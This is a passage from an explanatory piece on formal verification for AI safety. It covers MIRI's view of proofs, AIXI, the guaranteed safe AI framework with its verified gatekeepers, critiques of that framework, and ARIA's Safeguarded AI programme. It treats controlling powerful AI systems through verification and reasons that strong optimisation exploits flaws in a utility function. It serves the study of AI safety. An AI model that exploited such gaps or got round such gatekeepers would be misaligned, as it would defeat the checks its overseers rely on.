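| The utility function is right | Partly testable, otherwise assumed | Strong optimization exploits what the function leaves out |

Tests of the prior are limited. An agent can make accurate predictions about the actions it has taken and still be wrong in its other predictions, and testing whether an error is recoverable may require making the error.

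Proving that the utility function is right would require comparing it with a formal statement of what people want. If designers had such a statement and knew it was correct, they could use it as the utility function, and the proof would only confirm that they had copied it accurately. Designers can still prove that a utility function has particular properties, such as never assigning a higher value to a history with a recorded death than to one without, but somebody has to judge whether those properties are enough.

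Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because a good outcome must also be attainable and the agent must not be too unlucky. For example, a perfect chess player in a lost position still loses to another perfect player.

A seven-piece tablebase avoids most of these difficulties. The rules specify the world, the goal is exact, and the player has nothing to learn. The remaining premises are that the table is correct, the player follows it, and the starting position is not lost.

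Suppose each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is then 59%. A perfect proof of the theorem makes one premise certain and raises this chance to 66%, the most that work on the theorem can achieve. These figures are not estimates of the chance of a good outcome, which could still happen if a premise were false.

### What proofs add

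The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on AI alignment, set out its view of proofs in 2013 in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. The essay compares AI safety with cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking a certain encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number, and people called such systems "provably secure". MIRI gives three reasons why that phrase misleads:

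- Nobody has proved that factoring is hard.
- The formal definition of security may omit some attacks. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that Rabin's system became much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a chosen message. Other attackers measure how much power a computer uses while it decrypts.
- The proof may be wrong. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a digital signature scheme with a proof of its security, and two years later others broke it easily. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error.

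Machine checking greatly reduces the risk of errors in proofs, but it does not solve the other two problems.

MIRI concluded that an advanced AI system "might work" if its designers prove it correct and "definitely won't work" if they don't. The second claim is very strong, and MIRI supports it mainly by pointing to the complexity of the task. Plenty of unproved software works, but its developers usually find faults by letting it fail and then fix them, which would not help if the first failure were irreversible.

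MIRI suggested that designers of an advanced AI system might verify only a top layer that controls the rest. It did not expect anyone to verify the entire system. It thought that when Yudkowsky spoke of provably friendly AI, he probably meant proofs about the system's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world.

In a 2005 comment that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky explains why proofs about structure are still valuable. If the logical system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Other kinds of evidence do not have this property. If each step of a process has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance that every step succeeds is about 99% for ten steps but only about 0.005% for ten thousand. An AI system that rewrites itself many times may need reliability that does not fall with each rewrite.

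### Starting with unlimited computing power

Some alignment researchers study agents that no computer could run, and they often defend this with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because one move does not follow from another by necessity, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it could search every line to the end of the game. It took several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But Shannon, unlike Poe, already knew what the program had to compute.

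On this view, people who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less. AIXI is useful because its definition is complete, so researchers can work out exactly how a powerful reward maximizer would go wrong. Nobody has yet written an equally complete definition of an agent that would be good for people.

The method risks removing the difficult part of a problem when it simplifies it. Suppose we ask how an agent could trust a more capable successor. The problem becomes easy if the agent can simulate the successor exactly, but only because the agent must then be bigger than the successor. Researchers also cannot run such programs, so some mistakes go unnoticed for longer.

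### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a framework that aims to prove claims about outcomes. In it, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. In many versions, a gatekeeper lets an AI system's action through only after this check.

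*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used a formal tool to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they had not proved that the lander would survive. According to figures the paper cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

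Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks the billions of numbers inside a neural network are far too many for formal tools to handle. This second objection is weaker against a gatekeeper, which can check a proposed action without analysing the network that proposed it.

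*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model has to be a sound overapproximation, not an exact description, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. The water tank proof does this by allowing any inflow up to 5 litres per second, and an endgame table does it by allowing for every legal reply. If the tank's designers allow for 7 litres per second, they can restore the guarantee by closing the valve at a reading of 880, which keeps the level below 998 litres but means the tank stores a little less water.

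The defenders also propose monitoring the system while it runs. Suppose a flow meter starts closing the valve as soon as the inflow exceeds 5 litres per second. With the original threshold of 900 litres, the tank holds less than 970 litres when the valve starts closing, and an inflow of 7 litres per second adds at most 28 litres more. If the meter works, it protects the tank against surges of up to 7.5 litres per second.

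Another proposal keeps a simple backup controller ready to recover from errors. The verifier checks only that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next few steps. These short proofs are easier to find, but whether an error is recoverable still depends on the model.

The main disagreement is over how much this approach can guarantee. Dickson considers what it would take to predict whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the original proposals included narrower goals, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Such a theorem is much more realistic, but it wouldn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

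Overapproximation works well when loose limits are enough, as with the tank. It is less promising when an outcome depends on how people react to what an AI system tells them. A sound model might have to allow for almost any reaction, and the verifier would then approve almost nothing. The defenders reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes those assumptions explicit so people can inspect them.

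### What became of the programme

ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on this approach since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. It originally planned to fund specialised machine learning as well as mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped the machine learning part because general AI models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

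In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools. The original plan also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027. In August 2026 ARIA moved the wider research area, set out in Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), into one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, without changing any active funding.

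Software security suits formal proof better than biology does, because a program's rules are exact. In an earlier American programme, testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood them. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

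Ammann expects AI to make proofs much faster and cheaper to produce. People would then need to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions behind them. The revised plan includes research on tools to detect hidden assumptions and cases where a specification permits something nobody wanted.
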